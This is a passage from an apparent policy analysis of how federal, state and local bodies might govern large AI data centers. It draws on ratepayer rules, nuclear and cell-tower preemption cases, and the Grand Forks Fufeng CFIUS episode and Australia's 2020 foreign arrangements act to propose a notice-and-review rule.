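The pledge is voluntary, but a federal agency has already used it in a legal proceeding. In September FERC found that PJM's plan to buy 6.8 gigawatts of new capacity might spread the costs unfairly. On October 7 the Energy Department filed a statement supporting FERC and cited the pledge as a reason to charge data centers for the new supply. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) notes that this was a rare step. FERC had based its finding on the Federal Power Act, so the pledge added political weight to the argument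 but no legal force.

The stronger measure is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19. The House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1, according to KBFT's *Roll Call* (2026), and Trump signed it on December 3. Most of the act speeds up federal permits for power plants, pipelines and transmission lines and limits lawsuits against them, which is why many environmental groups and Native American tribes opposed it. It also requires data centers to pay for new generation and transmission, as CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* reported. Operators can build their own power sources instead.

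According to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), the version of BAAJA released on September 30, before the Senate amended it, would have given FERC 270 days to revise its policy on transmission prices so that utilities charge data centers for the transmission service they use. Further protections for other customers would have applied to data centers that demand 20 megawatts or more, and an owner couldn't have avoided them by splitting the load between several sites. The Senate kept the 20-megawatt threshold, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*. If it also kept the deadline, FERC must finish by the end of August 2027. In *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?*, McCarthy (2026) expects the commission's main difficulty to be deciding which of its new tasks to do first.

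The September version also required reports on how much power data centers use. These reports could interest the federal center that tests frontier models, since training one takes a great deal of power and a sudden rise at one site would show where to look. But power use alone doesn't distinguish training a model from running a finished one for customers. The bill's definitions mention AI training only as one use among several, alongside cloud services and cryptocurrency.

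The act leaves zoning and siting to state and local governments. A bill from Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the act's four authors, would take more authority from the states. According to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *GRID Savings Act Section-by-Section*, the bill would give FERC jurisdiction over connecting loads of 150 megawatts or more. For the largest sites, that would settle the question FERC avoided in June.

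### Guidance from the Commerce Department

Washington can also offer advice. At a conference on November 19, 2026, Matthew Plaster of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, said that NTIA had explored voluntary guidance for states on data center development. He suggested that states ease reporting requirements for developers that invest in the communities where they build, but didn't say which ones (Saxena, 2026, *NTIA Adviser Floats Data Center Guidance for States*). An executive of the data center company NTT told the conference that developers often reach a town without knowing what its officials will require.

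NTIA would be a natural channel for questions about frontier AI because it and the federal testing center are both part of the Commerce Department. Commerce could add a page to the guidance telling state agencies what to ask developers and whom to call about the answers. Congress wouldn't have to act, and no state could complain of coercion. But Plaster's only concrete suggestion would leave states with less information. NTIA also runs the broadband program whose money Trump threatened to withhold over state AI laws, so some states may distrust its advice.

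### Could a commission have to ask about frontier AI?

Congress could probably add a frontier AI standard to the 1978 list. The standard could say that a contract to supply a large data center should require the customer to report any failed safety audit, or any federal order against a model, that could sharply reduce the customer's power use. Each commission would have to consider the standard but could reject it. The Court upheld a similar requirement in 1982, and Congress can regulate both wholesale power and AI companies directly. Congress would need to add a purpose to the act, because a commission could properly discard anything that didn't affect the current ones, which are energy savings, efficiency and fair rates.

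If the answer is worrying, the commission's options depend on whether it treats the problem as one of cost or of danger. Its authority over cost is clear. Suppose a utility builds $2 billion of power plants for a data center whose minimum payments would cover only 80% of the cost if it closed. Other customers could have to cover the remaining $400 million. If the commission learned that a federal order might shut down the tenant's main AI model, it could demand a bank guarantee for that amount or raise the minimum payments. Pennsylvania's model tariff already provides for charges that continue after a customer suspends service. Those charges don't depend on the reason for the suspension, so the commission wouldn't have to understand the AI model.

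FERC's authority to regulate the dangers of AI models is doubtful. In 1976 civil rights groups asked the Supreme Court to make FERC's predecessor forbid job discrimination by the companies it regulated, arguing that the agency was supposed to serve the public interest. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission*, the Court held that "public interest" in the Federal Power Act means a plentiful supply of energy at reasonable prices. The agency could keep the costs of illegal discrimination out of customers' rates, but it couldn't police discrimination itself. State commissions work under their own statutes, some of them broader, but a company would surely cite the case if a commission refused it power because its models might help someone build a weapon.

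A commission might also consider an emergency term that lets the utility cut off a data center when a federal authority orders a model shut down. Grid operators are already developing the technical side. PJM's November proposal would require customers on its flexible services to reduce their use within five minutes when told to, and would end the service after a second failure. FERC's October decision suggests that states would have to write any rule about which retail customers lose power. But a cutoff would be a poor substitute for a direct order to the company. Many data centers have backup generators, some are building their own power plants, and a developer can run copies of its model in several states. A cutoff would also take power from every other tenant in the building.

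Getting a truthful answer would also be difficult. A duty to consider a standard doesn't force a data center's tenant to testify, and Louisiana's commission canceled even the subpoena about Meta's jobs and power demand. The energy secretary's right to take part in these hearings might help more. The department could present evidence from the federal testing center, if it could do so without revealing secrets. It could also cite the safety commitments that companies made in the White House accord, as it cited their electricity pledge at FERC.

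The Ratepayer Protection Act's two-year deadline would be too slow for this purpose. Louisiana's fast procedure decides on power plants for a data center in about nine months, so a commission could approve plants for several campuses before deciding whether to ask about the AI models run there.

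## Nuclear plants and cell towers: safety judged nationally, siting judged locally

A utility commission can ask what a data center will cost other customers, but it probably can't refuse power because the models inside are dangerous. Congress divided authority in a similar way for nuclear power in the 1950s and for cell towers in 1996. In both industries a national agency judges safety, while states or localities judge most other things. Courts have since decided several cases in which a state or city came close to regulating safety.

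### How the Atomic Energy Act divides the work

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. A company needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, to build and run a reactor. The NRC also sets the rules on radiation. States kept their authority over electric utilities. They decide whether a region needs more power, what kind of plant should supply it, where the plant may go and what customers pay.

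In 1959 Congress added a section on cooperation with the states, now in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*. Three of its rules could be useful for frontier AI:

- The NRC may sign an agreement with a governor that lets the state regulate radiation from certain materials. The governor must certify that the state has an adequate program, and the NRC must agree. The NRC may train the state's staff, and it may take the authority back to protect public health. It always keeps control over building and operating reactors.
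- When a company applies for a reactor license, the NRC must promptly notify the state where the reactor would stand. The state may offer evidence and question witnesses without having to support or oppose the license.
- The section leaves states and localities free to regulate activities "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards".

Because of the last rule, the legality of a state law on nuclear power can depend on the state's reason for passing it.

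### California's moratorium and the 1983 ruling

Used nuclear fuel stays dangerously radioactive, and the United States had no permanent place to put it. California's legislature set two conditions for new nuclear plants. The state energy commission had to find, for each plant, that there would be enough temporary storage for the used fuel. It also could not certify any new plant until it found that the federal government had approved a proven technology for permanent disposal.

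Pacific Gas and Electric and another utility sued. A trial judge ruled that federal law preempted both conditions, but an appeals court upheld the moratorium, as did the U.S. Supreme Court in *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983). The justices didn't rule on the storage condition because nobody could know whether California would ever find a plant's storage inadequate.

Justice Byron White, writing for seven justices, reasoned that the federal government has complete control over the safety and "nuclear" side of power generation, while states keep their traditional authority over economic questions. The outcome therefore depended on whether California's moratorium addressed safety or economics. The state argued that a plant with nowhere to send its waste is an unreliable investment, because it may have to close early if its storage fills up and nobody can predict the cost of disposal. The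 Court accepted this explanation, which put the moratorium outside the area under federal control.

The utilities also argued that the moratorium conflicted with federal policy, because the NRC was still licensing reactors despite the waste problem. White answered that a license permits a company to build a reactor but doesn't require it to. The NRC had found only that new plants would be safe, not that they made economic sense. Congress wanted to promote nuclear power, but not "at all costs", and it had left states to choose between nuclear and fossil fuel plants on economic grounds.

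If California had imposed the same moratorium because it considered new reactors too dangerous until the waste problem was solved, the moratorium would have failed, because Congress had given that judgment to the NRC. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, agreed with the result but thought a state should also be free to refuse reactors because of safety fears.

Tarlock (1983), in *California Need Not Go Nuclear*, reported that the ruling surprised many observers. A law journal article, *Pacific Gas and Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development*, objected that states could now block nuclear power for economic reasons despite a substantial federal interest in it. That description is fair. California still had its moratorium four decades later, so a state that cites economic reasons can keep out a technology that the federal government has licensed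 and wants to promote.

### Virginia's uranium and the question of motive

The 1983 ruling gives a state an incentive to describe a safety worry as an economic one. In *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed about how far courts should examine the motives behind such descriptions. The case concerned Virginia's ban on uranium mining, which the state adopted soon after the discovery of the country's largest known uranium deposit, 119 million pounds of ore under Coles Hill.

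To produce uranium, a company mines the ore, mills it into a concentrate, and stores the radioactive leftovers, called tailings. The NRC regulates milling and tailings everywhere but has no authority over mining on private land. The company that wanted to mine Coles Hill argued that Virginia's real aim in banning mining was to prevent milling and tailings, whose radiation only the NRC may regulate. It lost by six votes to three, but no opinion had a majority.

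Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's lead opinion that such cases generally depend on "what the State did, not why it did it". He warned that examining motives would lead legislators to debate less openly and turn to "secrecy and subterfuge", and lead lawyers to question governors under oath. Courts could also uphold one state's law and strike down an identical law in another. He wrote that the 1983 approach could still apply when a state law comes close to the core of federal power, as a ban on building reactors does.

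Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and two others agreed that the ban could stand but thought Gorsuch's discussion of motives went too far. They reasoned that because Congress had left private uranium mining unregulated, a state law on it survives "whatever the reason" the state passed it. Chief Justice John Roberts replied in dissent that a state may not regulate a subject it controls in order to regulate one it doesn't. Virginia, unlike California, had offered no reason apart from safety.

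Hammond (2019), in *Virginia's moratorium on uranium mining is not pre-empted*, concluded that the Supreme Court's approach to legislative purpose was unsettled, but that the case firmly supports state authority even where a state's stated motive is a pretext. At least six justices agreed that a court need not examine a state's motives when the federal government doesn't regulate the activity the state restricts. If Congress required a federal license to train a frontier model, a state ban on training would resemble California's ban on reactors, and judges would probably ask why the state had passed it. A state limit on data center buildings would be more like Virginia's ban on mining, and might survive even if every legislator who voted for it had talked about dangerous AI.

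### Cell towers and the 1996 act

Congress took a different approach to cell towers in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Cities and counties keep their zoning authority over where companies put towers and antennas, within limits. They may not unreasonably favor one provider over a competitor that offers an equivalent service. Their rules may not prohibit wireless service, directly or in effect, and they must decide on applications within a reasonable time.

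Congress also took away one ground for refusal. Antennas give off radio waves, which many residents fear are harmful. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets limits on these emissions, and a local government may not regulate a tower because of its emissions if the tower meets those limits. A town council can still reject a 50-foot tower on a residential street because it would look out of place, but not because residents think the FCC's limits are too lax.

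This rule is only as good as the federal limits. The FCC adopted them in 1996 and asked for comments on updating them in 2013, but it hadn't finished the review when it issued new rules to speed up construction in 2018. Montgomery County, Maryland, argued in court that the FCC should have finished the review first. The FCC then decided to keep the 1996 limits, and the judges dismissed the county's complaint as moot. In 2021 a different appeals court found that the FCC hadn't adequately explained why it dismissed evidence of harms other than cancer. Throughout this period, local governments could not act on their own doubts about the limits.

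### The FCC's 2018 orders

Fifth-generation (5G) wireless signals travel only short distances, so companies need thousands of small antennas, called small cells, often on utility poles. Wireless companies complained that local governments were slowing them down, and the FCC responded with two orders in August and September 2018. It relied on a federal ban on local rules that have "the effect of prohibiting" service, which it had interpreted since 1997 to cover any rule that "materially inhibits" a provider.

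The orders set limits on four kinds of local demand:

- **Fees.** The FCC presumed that a fee was lawful below about $500 for an application and $270 a year for each small cell. Anything higher had to approximate the local government's own reasonable costs and be no more than similar competitors paid.
- **Appearance.** Local rules had to be reasonable, no more burdensome than those for other infrastructure, objective, and published in advance.
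- **Time.** Local governments had 60 days to decide on an antenna for an existing structure and 90 days for anything else. The old limits were 90 and 150 days. The new ones covered every permit a company needed, not only zoning.
- **Moratoria.** A local government could not suspend permits, even for a fixed period, except in an emergency.

The fee limit made a large difference in some places. One city had asked for $20,000 per small cell plus $6,000 a year for each, and the company stopped building there. The annual charge for 1,000 small cells would have been $6 million, compared with $270,000 at the FCC's presumed rate.

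The FCC argued that high fees in one city also hurt people elsewhere, because companies must serve the big cities and the fees they pay there reduce what they can spend on less profitable areas. It cited a study by Corning, which makes fiber-optic cable, estimating that lower fees would free $2.4 billion for areas that hadn't been worth serving.

### What the Ninth Circuit upheld and struck down

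Dozens of local governments challenged the orders, and wireless companies complained that they didn't go far enough. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on both sets of complaints in *City of Portland v. United States* (2020).

The judges upheld the fee limits by two votes to one. Cities had argued that a fee can exceed a city's costs without keeping anybody out. The majority replied that the FCC could consider the combined effect of all such fees, since checking each of 89,000 state and local governments would be close to impossible. Judge Daniel Bress, dissenting on this point, wrote that a small town's $500 fee could be illegal because it was one cent above cost, while a big city's $2,000 fee was legal because it matched the city's costs. He also worried that the majority's reasoning had no limit, because almost any local rule costs companies something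 and their combined cost will always be large.

The judges also upheld the deadlines and the ban on moratoria. The deadlines are only presumptions, so a city can explain to a judge why it needs more time, and a company still has to sue if the city misses the deadline. Wireless companies wanted overdue applications to count as approved, but the court refused.

The court sided with the cities on rules about appearance. Congress had forbidden only *unreasonable* discrimination between providers, so the FCC couldn't require cities to treat physically different equipment alike. The court also struck down the requirement that standards be "objective", which would have stopped cities from asking that an antenna suit the character of a neighborhood. Cal Cities' *Court Restores Local Discretion Over Design Standards Involving Small Cell Wireless Facilities* (2020) called this part of the ruling an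 important victory but acknowledged that the court had largely upheld the orders.

The cities also argued that the orders commandeered them in violation of the Tenth Amendment. The court held that the orders instead gave private companies a federal right to build on certain terms, and that Congress may grant such a right even if local governments must then respect it. Congress could create the same kind of right for data centers.

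The cities also argued that they were acting as landlords when they rented out space on streets and poles, which would have protected them under the *Boston Harbor* case described earlier. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because cities manage their streets for the public and not for profit. The ruling weakens the argument for putting an AI safety term into a lease of public land. A county could still argue that its situation is different, because a data center developer can usually buy a site from somebody else, while a wireless company can't avoid a city's streets.

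The ruling might come out differently today. The judges deferred to the FCC's reading of ambiguous parts of the statute, and the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024. An agency that tried to cap local fees on data centers would need clearer authority from Congress than the FCC had.

### Applying the two models to data centers

Christian Britschgi of Reason, a libertarian magazine, cited the 1996 act in September 2026 as a precedent for a federal override of local limits on data centers. But the nuclear and cell tower models would affect local terms quite differently. In the table below, a national agency judges the safety of frontier models in both cases.

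| Local term | Nuclear model | Cell tower model |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on noise, water and distance from homes | Survive | Survive, unless they effectively keep data centers out |
| A pause on permits because of electric bills, like New York's | Survives, as California's did | Fails, even if it is temporary |
| A mandatory payment of $1 million per megawatt | Probably survives as an economic condition | Fails unless local costs are about that high |
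| Refusal of a tax abatement | Survives | Survives, because the company can still build |
| A bank guarantee in case a federal order shuts down the tenant's model | Survives if its purpose is financial | Probably survives if it matches a real cost |
| An audit of the tenant's models to protect the public | Fails | Fails if the models meet the federal standard |

The nuclear model would let states keep nearly everything they now ask of data centers, including all eight of Louisiana's areas and New York's pause. The cell tower model would take much more authority from localities. Its deadlines would also need to change, because 90 days may be enough to judge an antenna but not a 10-million-square-foot campus.

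Neither law requires a local government to subsidize anyone. A county may refuse a nuclear plant a tax abatement because it can't afford one, and the FCC's orders only limit what a city may charge. So under either model, a granting body that disliked a project could refuse to support it, which might be enough to stop a project like Hyperion.

A safety condition attached to local support is harder to classify. One example is the county whose $40 million abatement ends if the tenant fails a safety audit. Under the nuclear model, the county's lawyers would advise it to justify the condition by its investment in the site, as they would under *Boston Harbor*. The commissioners would also be safer not mentioning bioweapons at the public hearing, because a judge who followed Roberts would ask about their motives, though one who followed Gorsuch might not. This rule would reward officials for hiding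 their concerns, which makes it a poor basis for public decisions about risk.

### Reserving safety to a body with no binding standard

The NRC can refuse to license a reactor, and the FCC's emission limits are binding. CAISI and the NSA have no such power over frontier models, and developers take part in their tests voluntarily. If Congress made the safety of frontier models the exclusive responsibility of either agency without giving that agency more power, no government in the United States could require a developer to make a model safe before releasing it.

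Courts are somewhat reluctant to accept this outcome. Gorsuch thought it "more than a little unlikely" that Congress had meant to leave both state and federal authorities unable to regulate the special risks of uranium mining. Ginsburg's opinion, which had three votes, relied on the same gap in federal regulation. So a state could defend its frontier AI law by pointing out that no federal agency regulates the subject, but this argument helps only when the federal statute is unclear. If Congress plainly forbids states to regulate the development of AI models, as the White House's March 2026 framework recommends, judges will have to enforce the ban even if no federal rule replaces the state ones.

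The 1996 act has a better design. A city loses its power over a tower's emissions only if the tower complies with the FCC's limits, so without federal limits the city would keep that power. Congress could write the same condition into an AI law by barring state and local safety requirements only for models that have passed a binding federal test. A developer that declined the test would remain subject to New York's RAISE Act, any conditions in a county's tax abatement, and whatever other states adopted. Developers would therefore have a reason to want a federal standard and to submit to it.

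Under this condition, a weak or outdated standard would displace local rules just as completely as a good one. The FCC's emission limits dated from 1996 and still protected towers from local objections more than 20 years later. Frontier models change far faster than antennas, and a test from 2026 might miss the most dangerous abilities of a model released two years later. Congress could make the protection expire unless the federal agency renewed its standard every year or so.

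### For and against the division

Expertise is the strongest reason to judge safety nationally. Even a small federal testing center is better placed to judge a frontier model than a county commission. Uniform rules would also prevent duplicate audits. A developer might lease space in data centers in ten states, and ten different audits of the same model would cost more than one without necessarily making it safer. Local authorities would still decide the questions they know best, such as whether the aquifer can supply the cooling system.

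The division also suits data centers better than reactors or towers in one way. People who live near a reactor have an obvious claim to a say in its safety because it threatens them. A misused model threatens the data center's neighbors no more than anyone else, so a county wouldn't make its residents safer from misuse by rejecting the building.

The case against dividing safety and siting decisions this way starts with consent. Neighbors of a data center may object to what the company does there, and under either model officials would have to ignore that objection or disguise it. AI Now's argument for regulating AI and its buildings together is partly an argument against this. Local refusals can also make a national government take a risk seriously. California's moratorium didn't solve the nuclear waste problem, but it made the lack of a solution expensive for the industry.

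A national safety agency may also have conflicting goals. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave the regulatory work to the new NRC. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose job is to help American companies sell their products. Giving CAISI exclusive authority over frontier AI would recreate some of that conflict unless Congress made it independent.

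There are options between exclusive federal control and 50 separate regulators. Under an arrangement like the NRC's agreements with governors, a federal authority could certify New York's DIGIT or the auditors in Illinois to check developers against a national standard. It could also train their staff and withdraw the certification if they did the job badly. The NRC's duty to notify states would be even easier to copy. A federal agency reviewing a frontier model could notify the states in which the developer trains it and let them submit evidence. Louisiana's officials would then know something about what Meta was doing at Hyperion before deciding whether to extend its tax exemption, without having to test the model themselves.

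## Grand Forks and Australia: national security review of local deals

Officials in Grand Forks, North Dakota, spent most of 2022 trying to find out whether the federal government considered a proposed corn mill near an air base a threat. They had promised tax breaks and new infrastructure to the Chinese company that wanted to build it. Towns that argue about cell towers can rely on a federal agency's existing decision about which emissions are safe, but Grand Forks had no similar decision to rely on. Australia had addressed a related problem in 2020 with a law that requires its states to notify the foreign minister of certain agreements.

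### What the city promised and what it knew

In November 2021, Fufeng Group, a Chinese maker of food and feed ingredients, picked Grand Forks for its first American factory. Local governments had offered 25 sites, according to the City of Grand Forks' *Fufeng Group Ltd. Selects Grand Forks as U.S. Manufacturing Site* (2021), and the region's development agency expected 233 direct jobs and 525 indirect ones. The $700 million plant was planned for a 370-acre site about 12 miles from Grand Forks Air Force Base.

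As part of the support, Fufeng would pay no tax on 90% of the property's value for ten years and on 75% for ten more. City Administrator Todd Feland estimated that the remaining 10% would bring in more than $1 million a year, according to The New Lede's *Plans for a Chinese corn mill in North Dakota spur uproar* (2022). On that estimate, local governments would have given up more than $165 million over 20 years if the plant's taxable value stayed the same. The city also planned over $96 million in water, wastewater and other infrastructure, using state, federal and local grants. It expected to recover the money from Fufeng through utility rates and fees.

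The council approved a development agreement on February 22, 2022. Residents had already brought up the air base, but Feland told reporters that "to date, there is no concern from a national security perspective," according to AP's *Grand Forks gives initial nod to Chinese corn milling plant* (2022). In April, an Air Force major wrote a memo warning about the purchase, according to a CNBC report relayed by the conservative site BizPac Review in *How China scored so much US farmland* (2022). Later that month, Mayor Brandon Bochenski met privately with the FBI and said afterward that the meeting had raised no red flags, according to Barrett's *Fufeng project prompts city meeting with FBI* (2022), a report for the local radio station KNOX.

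In May, a commission that advises Congress on China cited the purchase as a risk, noting the base's intelligence and surveillance work, according to Holland & Knight (2023). In July, three senators asked for a federal review. Governor Doug Burgum, who had endorsed the mill, supported their request. In August, he observed that the senators had "access to national security briefings and information not available to local and state officials," according to North Dakota Governor's Office (2022). Those officials included the council members who had to vote on the mill.

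### A review that ended without an answer

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies, chaired by the Treasury, that reviews foreign purchases for security risks. The city couldn't start a review itself. In July, Bridget Reineking, an attorney who works on CFIUS cases, suggested that the council ask Fufeng to submit its land purchase for review, but warned that CFIUS might lack jurisdiction. Fufeng filed on July 27.

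CFIUS asked for a second filing at the end of August. Feland explained that it was trying to determine whether buying the land amounted to buying a "U.S. business", because it could consider the security question only in that case (Sweeney, 2022, *CFIUS requests more info from Fufeng*). The city paused construction. In October the air base suspended official contact with city leaders to protect the independence of the review (Barrett, 2022, *GFAFB reacts to CFIUS review*). It canceled meetings and postponed its annual address to the community, so the city lost regular contact with the people best placed to describe the risk.

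Fufeng announced the result on December 13, and Sweeney (2022) published CFIUS's letter in *Fufeng 'looks forward' to building GF plant*. The committee had concluded that the purchase wasn't a "covered transaction", so it had no authority to go further. It gave no detailed reason. National Law Review suggests that buying undeveloped land probably counted as starting a new business rather than buying an existing one.

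CFIUS has separate rules for land near military sites on a published list, which did not include Grand Forks. A finding of no jurisdiction is not clearance, though it is easily mistaken for it, and Fufeng said it looked forward to building. The Air Force or the Defense Department might have had concerns that confidentiality rules kept them from discussing, according to a comment in South China Morning Post's *Chinese agribusiness giant Fufeng gets US federal clearance*.

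### The letter that settled it

Andrew Hunter, an assistant secretary of the Air Force, gave the Air Force's view in a letter to North Dakota's two senators dated January 27, 2023. Senator John Hoeven's office released the letter four days later (*Hoeven, Cramer*, 2023). Hunter acknowledged that CFIUS lacked jurisdiction but called the project "a significant threat to national security with both near- and long-term risks". An Associated Press story in The Independent noted that he didn't specify the risks or offer evidence against Fufeng.

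Bochenski asked the council to stop the project the same day. He said the city's only two options were to refuse to connect the site to industrial infrastructure and to deny building permits. He also called the federal response "slow and contradictory" and asked what it meant for other local businesses and people with Chinese connections, including an aircraft manufacturer and students at the University of North Dakota. Council President Dana Sande, one of the mill's strongest supporters, told Sweeney (2023), in *ND Senators*, that he was "certainly not in position to argue" with the Air Force. The council voted 5–0 on February 6 to end the project, with two members absent.

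The letter had no legal force. The Air Force can't order a city council to refuse a permit, and Congress probably couldn't either under the anti-commandeering rule. Hunter succeeded because the council couldn't check his judgment and had strong reasons to accept it. News of a Chinese spy balloon over Montana broke between the letter and the vote, and *Buying the Heartland* (McGregor 2023) describes a hostile crowd at the meeting.

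The city could also cancel the deal under July 2022 amendments to the agreement, according to City of Grand Forks' *Fufeng USA Development*. Fufeng had provided $5 million in credit in case the project failed, which more than covered the $3.39 million the city had spent specifically on the plant. Barrett (2023) reported in *GF council receives Fufeng infrastructure updates* that the city had committed another $3.67 million to annexation and general upgrades. Despite its right to cancel, the city needed a 90-day standstill agreement with Fufeng to postpone a possible lawsuit. It formally ended the deal only on April 20, and Fufeng kept the land.

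A federal official could write a similar letter to a county about a frontier developer. The county could act on it more freely if its agreement already allowed cancellation on security grounds and the company had put up money for the roads and pipes. But the Air Force had a longstanding base near Grand Forks to protect. A small testing center in Washington would have less authority with county commissioners, particularly if the company disputed its findings and the center couldn't publish them.

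### Wider federal jurisdiction over land

In May 2023, the Treasury proposed adding eight installations to the list for land purchases. Its final rule, *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Transactions by Foreign Persons Involving Real Estate* (2023), took effect on September 22. Mondaq's *CFIUS Expands List of Sensitive Military and Government Facilities* lists Grand Forks among the eight and gives the radius as 99 miles, which easily includes Fufeng's site. According to McGregor, as many as 27 state legislatures had by then considered or passed their own limits on Chinese purchases of farmland.

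A further rule in November 2024 added 59 installations in 30 states, 40 with a one-mile radius and 19 with a 100-mile radius, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *Treasury Expands CFIUS's Real Estate Jurisdiction* (2024). The U.S. Department of the Treasury rejected requests for an outright ban on foreign purchases near bases in its *Definition of Military Installation and the List of Military Installations*, saying that CFIUS must judge each transaction on its facts. CFIUS can negotiate or impose conditions, and the president can block a purchase. Neither rule is retroactive, so neither covers Fufeng's land, and filing remains voluntary.

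This system can cover buildings that house computers. In May 2024 President Biden ordered a company majority-owned by Chinese nationals to sell land it was using to mine cryptocurrency within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming. The company hadn't notified CFIUS, which learned of the purchase from a public tip. But CFIUS has authority only when there is a foreign buyer or investor. Meta is an American company, so CFIUS can't review its Louisiana campus, and couldn't even if the campus were near a base.

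### Australia's 2020 Act

In 2018 and 2019 the Australian state of Victoria signed two agreements with China's National Development and Reform Commission, the country's central planning agency. The agreements covered cooperation on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of investment in foreign ports, railways and other infrastructure. Australia's federal government had declined to join the initiative. In December 2020 the federal Parliament passed the Foreign Relations (State and Territory Arrangements) Act, which lets the foreign minister review and cancel such agreements.

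The Act covers states, territories, local councils and public universities when they make an arrangement with a foreign government or one of its agencies, provinces or cities. It also covers arrangements with foreign universities that their governments control. The arrangement need not be legally binding. How much a public body has to do in advance depends on who is signing:

- A state or territory government that wants an agreement with a foreign national government needs the minister's approval before it negotiates and again before it signs. If the minister doesn't decide within 30 days, the agreement may go ahead.
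- For other arrangements, such as a sister-city agreement, the public body must notify the minister before signing but doesn't have to wait for approval. The minister can still step in.

The minister may act if an arrangement would harm Australia's foreign relations or conflict with its foreign policy. This test is loose because the policy need not be written down or published. The minister can forbid a proposed arrangement, declare an existing one invalid, or require the public body to change or end it. Governments also had to report their existing arrangements.

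By April 2021 they had reported more than 1,000 agreements. On April 21 Foreign Minister Marise Payne canceled four, all Victoria's: the two Belt and Road agreements, a 2004 education agreement with Iran and a 1999 scientific agreement with Syria. Victoria didn't challenge the decision in court. China objected, and in May it suspended a regular economic dialogue with Australia. Victoria lost little directly, since the Belt and Road agreements set out areas for cooperation without committing the state to particular projects.

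The Act has a large gap because it doesn't count a foreign company that operates commercially as a foreign entity, even if a government owns the company. In 2015 the Northern Territory leased the port of Darwin to Landbridge, a privately owned Chinese company, for 99 years, and the minister can't cancel that lease under the Act. The Act wouldn't have covered Grand Forks' agreement with Fufeng either. Australia reviews foreign companies' purchases under a separate investment law.

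The minister can cancel a private deal only if it carries out an agreement between governments, in which case the minister can cancel both, whoever the parties to the deal are. A builder hired under Victoria's Belt and Road framework could have lost its contract this way. A state's tax deal with Meta or Microsoft normally does not carry out such an agreement.

### A notice-and-review rule for large AI data centers

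A rule for AI data centers would have to cover domestic companies as well as foreign ones. The EU already requires governments to get approval before they pay many kinds of subsidy, though it reviews them mainly for their effect on competition. The table compares the two security systems with a possible American rule, which is illustrative and not a pending bill.

| | CFIUS review of land | Australia's Act | Possible rule for AI data centers |
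|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives notice | The parties to the purchase, voluntarily | The state, council or university | The company, before it signs for local support |
| Trigger | A foreign buyer or tenant near a listed site | An arrangement with a foreign government body | 50 megawatts or more, if a frontier developer will use the site |
| Time for review | Usually up to 105 days, including the president's decision | 30 days for agreements between governments | 30 days, with 45 more for difficult cases |
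| Test | Risk to national security | Harm to foreign relations, or conflict with foreign policy | Protection of models from theft, and compliance with a national safety standard |
| Strongest result | The president blocks or reverses the purchase | The minister cancels the arrangement | A ban on training frontier models at the site |

The duty to notify should fall on the company rather than the county because the anti-commandeering rule bars Congress from ordering states and their local governments to carry out federal programs. In Printz v. United States (1997), the Supreme Court left open whether Congress may require states merely to hand over information, and a duty on companies avoids that question. It also avoids conflict with nondisclosure agreements, since the county wouldn't have to reveal the company's name. Notice should be mandatory, as the cryptocurrency case suggests, and Congress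 could deny bonus depreciation to a company that failed to file.

The size threshold could start from a rough calculation based on the RAISE Act's cutoff of 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might sustain 40% of that. Reaching 10²⁶ in 90 days would then take about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw 45 megawatts. Newer chips need less power for the same work, so Congress would have to lower the figure over time or let the reviewing agency adjust it. Companies could also split a training run between smaller sites, so the rule would need to count those sites together. The trigger's second condition, use by a frontier developer, would exempt ordinary cloud and cryptocurrency sites.

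The reviewing body would most likely be in the Commerce Department, which houses the federal testing center and administers export controls. The testing center would need a much larger budget because there could be many sites to review. Nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers are waiting to connect to New York's grid, which could mean up to 240 sites of 50 megawatts there alone, though frontier developers would use only some of them. The NSA would have to help assess the risk of theft by foreign spies.

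Fufeng waited four and a half months after its first filing to learn that CFIUS had no jurisdiction. Australia's 30-day deadline, with automatic approval if the minister does not respond, is better suited to a company choosing between states. But automatic approval could let an understaffed reviewer pass every deal without reading it. Commerce should at least tell the county whether it finished a review or ran out of time, so that nobody mistakes silence for clearance, as some people did in Grand Forks.

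The test a reviewer would apply is the hardest part to write. A site's guards, staff and network matter a good deal to whether a thief can copy a model, but whether the model will help somebody build a weapon depends little on where a company trains it. A reviewer of sites can therefore judge security better than model behavior. On behavior, it could check only whether the developer meets a standard that applies everywhere. Until Congress sets one, Commerce could ask whether the company has kept its commitments under the White House accord.

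The finding could also be purely advisory, with Commerce reporting it to the county and the county deciding whether to go ahead. Grand Forks backed down in response to less than such a finding, and advice raises few constitutional problems. Yet a county that badly wants a project might ignore the advice, and the company could respond to a warning in one county by moving to another. For a serious security risk, Congress would need to give Commerce power over the company itself.

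### Delay, politics and secrecy

A 30-day review could run during negotiations, which often take longer than that. Fufeng evaluated sites for 16 months before it chose one. A late objection can delay a project more than an early review, as Grand Forks discovered. Companies would still object that another review slows construction while China builds. This objection is stronger when a project already faces a utility commission, state permits and a grid study, each with its own requirements and schedule. Commerce could reduce the burden by clearing a developer's safety practices once a year and reviewing only the security of each new site.

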